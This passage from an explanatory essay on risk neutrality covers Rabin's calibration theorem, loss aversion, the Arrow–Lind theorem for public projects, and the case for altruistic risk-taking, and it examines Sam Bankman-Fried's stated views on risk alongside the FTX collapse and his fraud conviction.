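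A press report from that September, which Liu and Longstaff quote, says lenders demanded more collateral from such funds, forcing them to abandon trades or sell other holdings at fire-sale prices. Liu and Longstaff suggest that the real problem may have been unrealistic expectations rather than excessive borrowing, since large early losses are normal even for an investor who follows the best strategy. This is too generous to Long-Term Capital, because the investor in their model borrows no more than is good for her and the gap is certain to close. According to the same press report, the fund was also betting on the direction of interest rates, where it could hope for a gain only on average.

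## Arguments for and against being risk neutral

Risk neutrality looks reckless when it means staking everything on one coin flip, but almost anyone should be close to risk neutral about very small bets. People have also defended risk neutrality for governments, which can spread a loss over millions of taxpayers, and for donors who plan to give their winnings away.

### Small stakes

Expected value is a good guide when the stakes are small, as Bernoulli noticed. Someone with logarithmic utility and $100,000 who stakes $100 on the 60/40 coin has an expected gain of $20 and a risk premium of only about 5 cents.

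Many people are much more cautious than that, and in 2000 Matthew Rabin proved that concave utility can't sensibly explain why. In one of his examples, a person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, and would do so however rich she was. If she maximises the expected utility of her wealth and her utility is concave, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all, even a billion dollars. This is Rabin's *calibration theorem* at work:

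1. She refuses the small bet, so gaining $110 adds less utility than losing $100 takes away.
2. She would refuse it again if she were $110 richer. The second $110 therefore adds at most 10/11 as much utility as the first, the third at most 10/11 as much as the second, and so on. However much she wins, the total can't exceed 11 times what the first $110 adds.
3. Losses mount up instead of shrinking. By the same reasoning, losing $1,000 costs her at least 15 times what the first $110 adds.
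4. Since 15 is more than 11, no prize can make up for an even chance of losing $1,000.

The exponential bettor with *a* = 0.01 has the same problem. She refuses any bet with an even chance of losing $70, however much she could win. Exponential utility is convenient for calculations, but real people are not that timid.

Rabin also has an example that answers the objection that nobody refuses the small bet at every level of wealth. Suppose a person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever she has less than $350,000, and we know nothing about her choices above that. If she has $340,000, she must turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

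A better explanation of everyday caution is *loss aversion*, which means minding losses more than one enjoys equal gains, measured from one's current wealth. Someone who counts each dollar lost as two refuses to risk $100 to win $110 on a coin flip, but accepts a flip that risks $1,000 to win $2,500. The kink in her utility stays at her current wealth as she wins or loses, so her caution over small bets does not lead to absurd caution over large ones.

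Giving up expected utility would not be enough by itself. Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to many rival theories. The trouble comes from assuming that people judge a bet by their final wealth, as the standard theory and most of these rivals do. Loss aversion drops that assumption, and a loss-averse person can still maximise expected utility, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't require outcomes to be levels of wealth.

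Rabin's theorem therefore supports being nearly risk neutral over small stakes for anyone who cares only about her final wealth. Loss aversion explains why people are more cautious than this, but it does less to justify their caution. Someone who refuses a thousand independent coin flips, each risking $100 to win $110, gives up $5,000 on average. If she took them all, she would lose money overall only about 7% of the time.

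However, the bets have to be small in total. A trader with a thousand small positions that all lose money when the stock market falls effectively has one large position.

### Risks spread over many owners

A large risk can become many small ones if enough people share it. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind applied this idea to public projects in their 1970 paper *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (reprinted as Arrow and Lind 2000). The *Arrow–Lind theorem* says that as a government divides a project's gains and losses among more taxpayers, the total cost of the risk approaches zero, provided the project's result is independent of their other income. With enough taxpayers, the government should then judge the project by its expected value alone.

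When many people share a project, each person's share of the risk becomes small. Gallagher and Snow call it more decisive that the total cost of the risk also becomes small, even though more people bear it. The risk premium on a small bet grows with the square of the stake, so doubling the number of people who share a project cuts each person's premium to a quarter and halves the total.

Suppose a government stakes $1 million on the 60/40 coin, for an expected gain of $200,000, and divides the result equally among taxpayers who have exponential utility with *a* = 0.0001:

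| Taxpayers | Stake each | Cost of risk to each | Total cost of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000 | $4,685 | $469,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $48.57 | $48,600 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $0.48 | $4,800 |
| 1,000,000 | $1 | $0.00005 | $48 |

A group of a hundred taxpayers should refuse the project, but a group of a thousand should accept it, and a group of a million can treat it almost exactly as a risk-neutral agent would.

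Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes Arrow and Lind's explanation that their result comes from spreading each risk over many people, not from the government's ability to pool many investments. Samuelson made the same distinction when he said that insurers reduce risk by dividing it.

The independence condition matters a great deal. Suppose the coin stands for the state of the economy, so each of the million taxpayers also earns $2,000 more than usual on heads and $2,000 less on tails. Because the project now pays them when they are already well off, its total value falls from almost $200,000 to about $2,700, and adding more taxpayers does not help. If instead their other income is $2,000 lower on heads and $2,000 higher on tails, the project works like insurance and is worth about $382,000, well above its expected value.

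In *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, Foldes and Rees (1977) doubt that real projects often meet the theorem's conditions. Arrow and Lind assume that a project has no further effects on tax revenue. In Foldes and Rees's example, an irrigation scheme raises farmers' incomes, and the farmers pay tax on the extra. The farmers' incomes also depend heavily on whether the scheme works, so the farmers bear much more than an equal share of its risk.

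Some risks can't be divided. If a dam bursts, the people living below it may lose their homes, however many taxpayers shared the cost of building it.

The theorem is also an argument for risk neutrality in large companies. If millions of people each hold a small part of their savings in a company's shares, they should want its managers to accept any bet that has positive expected value and is unrelated to the rest of the economy. But most companies earn more when the economy does well, so their shareholders have reason to care about much of the risk.

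### Money meant for others

A second car is usually worth less to its owner than the first, but a second malaria net can protect another child just as well as the first. If every dollar a donor gives does the same amount of good, and she wants to do as much good as she can, her utility is linear in the money she gives away.

Sam Bankman-Fried became the best-known defender of this argument. He founded the trading firm Alameda Research and, in 2019, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He said he planned to give away almost everything he earned, and he was a prominent supporter of *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

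In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice to people in that movement, he reasoned that good causes could absorb at least $100 billion before a donor risked running out of worthwhile uses, so a donor should be "pretty aggressive" and try to "hit home runs". Bankman-Fried completely agreed when his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that gambling $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual, but "not so crazy" for an altruist.

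He gave the founding of FTX as an example. He was the most optimistic person at the company and put the chance of success at 20%, but he went ahead because the possible profits were so large. Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, points out that this has little to do with risk neutrality, because most risk-averse people would also be attracted by a one-in-five chance of building a hugely profitable company with not much to lose if it fails.

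#### More than the Kelly fraction

In a 2020 Twitter thread that Constantin quotes, Bankman-Fried imagined someone with $100,000 who gets one chance to bet at odds of 10,000 to 1, with a 10% chance of winning. The Kelly fraction, the share of wealth that maximises long-run growth, is about 10%, or $10,000. He thought that reasonable in many cases, but said he would bet more like $50,000 himself, because his utility function was "closer to linear" than logarithmic.

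His stake suggests otherwise, because a risk-neutral bettor would put in the whole $100,000. If his relative risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth, staking exactly half implies a value of about 0.76, which is closer to logarithmic utility (1) than to linear utility (0). His wealth would still grow in the long run if he always staked five times the Kelly fraction on this bet, though much more slowly than if he staked the Kelly fraction itself. On the 60/40 coin, the same habit would mean staking everything he has, so his first loss would ruin him.

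Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, expressed a similar view on her blog. She wrote that most people hold back because their utility is more like the logarithm of their wealth and they don't want to lose everything, but that "this blog endorses double-or-nothing coin flips and high leverage." She was at least half joking, since she also called the cautious people "lame". The post is therefore weak evidence of how she would size a real bet.

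#### Doubling the Earth

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether a utilitarian should be risk neutral about the welfare of society. "Yes, that I feel very strongly about," he said. Cowen then offered him a game he could play repeatedly, with a 51% chance each time of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything.

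Bankman-Fried wanted to be sure the two Earths would not interact, because people from the first might have settled the second anyway. He also asked how anyone could know the offer was real. Setting those doubts aside, he accepted the hypothetical offer. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, he replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.22, all of it from a 1 in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths. This is the same strategy as the all-in coin bettor's, with a smaller edge and much higher stakes.

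He said that expected values work well as long as all the numbers are finite, but that nobody he knew of had thought about infinite amounts of value and come away satisfied.

Cowen's question was about welfare, not money. Someone who is strictly risk neutral about the good she does should still be risk averse about money if the second billion does less good than the first.

#### When staking everything is right

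Linear utility can be right even for matters of life and death. Suppose 1,000 patients have a fatal disease, and a charity can afford to treat 100 of them, whom it will choose by lottery. Someone offers the charity a single double-or-nothing bet of its whole budget on the 60/40 coin. Each patient has a 10% chance of treatment without the bet. Taking it gives the charity a 60% chance of being able to treat 200 patients, which raises each patient's chance to 12%.

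Every patient who wants to live should hope the charity takes the bet, even though there is a 40% chance that it will then treat nobody. A trustee who refused because she disliked the risk would put her own peace of mind ahead of the patients' chances.

The case depends on the offer being a single all-or-nothing bet. If the charity could choose its stake and play as often as it liked before the patients needed treatment, it should make small bets, as in Haghani and Dewey's capped game, because these would almost certainly win enough to treat everyone.

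A small donor to a large cause also has good reason to be nearly risk neutral. If she gives $10,000 to a field that spends $1 billion a year, her gift won't noticeably change how much good the next dollar does, so a gift twice as large does almost exactly twice as much good.

#### Diminishing returns

When 80,000 Hours interviewed Bankman-Fried, it described him as the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist projects.

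Constantin accepts that $2,000 buys twice as many malaria nets as $1,000, but denies that the same holds for billions. A very large gift changes the organisation that receives it, and the money has to be spread across many projets, with the donor funding the best first. FTX's own charitable fund mostly supported small, new organisations, which can't absorb unlimited money by doing more of the same. Bankman-Fried half conceded the point to Cowen, saying that effective altruists would need to find new ways to spend money before they could use all they expected to have.

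In *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, Wiblin later withdrew his simpler claims. The original introduction to the interview had said that a donor choosing between a certain $1 billion and a 10% chance of $15 billion should "just go with whatever has the highest expected value". Wiblin now leaned towards the certain $1 billion, though he accepted that there was a theoretical case for either. He added that returns diminish faster in small fields than in large ones such as global poverty relief.

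Suppose the good done is proportional to the logarithm of all the money that goes to a cause. By a rough calculation, the gamble then does more good on average than the certain billion if other donors provide more than about $11.5 billion, and less good if they provide less.

This is the strongest objection to Bankman-Fried's argument because it accepts his aim of doing as much good as possible. Constantin also criticises him for rejecting the Kelly fraction, but that objection is less persuasive because, as Constantin grants, all-in betting maximises expected money.

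#### Donors who lose together

The argument for small donors being risk neutral also assumes that their bets are independent. Suppose 10,000 donors each have $10,000 for the same cause, and each bets all of it on a coin flip with a 60% chance of doubling the money and a 40% chance of losing it. If each donor bets on a separate flip, the expected total for the cause is $120 million, with a standard deviation of only about $1 million. If they all bet on the same flip, the expected total is still $120 million, but there is a 40% chance that the cause will get nothing.

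Donors who made their money in the same industry are closer to the second case. When cryptocurrency prices fall, all donors who hold cryptocurrency have less to give, and the projects they support lose several sources of income at once. Each donor should therefore be more cautious than she would be if she considered only her own share of the funding.

#### Edges that aren't there

A risk-neutral bettor stakes as much on a doubtful edge of 1% as on a well-established edge of 20%. In Cowen's game, if the player overestimated the chance of winning by two percentage points, the bet would be a bad one, and the player would still stake the world on it.

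People who search for good bets are especially likely to overestimate their edge. Suppose someone tests 100 fair coins by flipping each 25 times. There is an 89% chance that at least one will land heads 18 times or more, which makes it look as if it has at least a 72% chance of heads. If she then stakes everything on that coin at even money, she has no edge and a 50% chance of losing it all.

Bankman-Fried told 80,000 Hours that the chance he would end up giving away less than $1 billion was below 10%, and that "something real bad would have to happen" for that to be the outcome. He admitted that he was more or less making up the numbers. FTX failed within the year. One failure can't refute his estimate, but it is a reason to distrust such estimates when so much depends on them.

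#### Other people's losses

The charity's patients would all choose the bet, but in Cowen's game everyone alive has a 49% chance of dying, and the benefit goes to people who don't yet exist. Bankman-Fried was willing to count new lives as making up for lost ones, and he agreed with Cowen that it is cheaper to create new happy people than to extend existing lives. Someone who doesn't think new lives make up for lost ones has no reason to play, even if she is risk neutral about the welfare of people who exist now.

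Losses on other people's money raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a trader secretly stakes half of a customer's savings on the 60/40 coin and passes any winnings on to the customer. Her expected gain is 10% of her savings. But if she has logarithmic utility and no other wealth, the bet is as bad for her as a certain loss of about 3%. A utilitarian trader should count her loss in full, so he can't treat her utility as linear in money just because he plans to give his own money away.

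Wiblin also points out in his clarification that a failed gamble can leave a donor's cause worse off than if he had done nothing. Real risk-taking can do harm well beyond the stake, which is the most that the hypothetical gambler can lose.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried had used its customers' money for trading, and a court later convicted him of fraud and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon.

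At the trial, Ellison testified for the prosecution about Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk. According to Michigan Public (2023), she recalled him saying he would risk losing $10 million on a coin flip if he could win more than that. She also said that in 2021 he wanted Alameda to put $3 billion into speculative investments in startups, and that it was her job to work out how this might affect the firm's balance sheet.

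Marginal Revolution's *Blast from the past, SBF edition* (2023) reproduces a courtroom report in which Caroline Ellison recalled that Sam Bankman-Fried was willing to flip a coin that might destroy the world, if a win would make it twice as good. White, in *The FTX trial, day five*, gives the odds as fifty-fifty. At those odds, a win that only doubled the world's value would leave its expected value unchanged, so a risk-neutral agent would be indifferent to the bet.

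Her testimony is good evidence that he took his views on risk seriously in business, but it does not show that those views caused the collapse. Many people who know nothing about the Kelly fraction commit fraud, often to hide losses they have already made.

The collapse is also not a clean test of risk neutrality as a rule for betting. A donor who stakes all of his own money can lose only what he has, but Bankman-Fried was also staking customers' deposits. Like a borrower with limited liability, he stood to keep the winnings while the customers bore much of the loss. Even an honest risk-neutral bettor expects to go broke sooner or later, so one bankruptcy can't show that the rule is wrong by its own standard. Winning his bets would not have vindicated him either. Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* reports that the appeals court also upheld an $11 billion forfeiture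 order and found that his claim that he could have repaid the customers made no difference.

The theory explains why a risk-neutral bettor might be tempted to use her customers' money. Once she has staked all her own money on a good bet, she still expects to gain from every further dollar she can get, including dollars that customers have left in her care.
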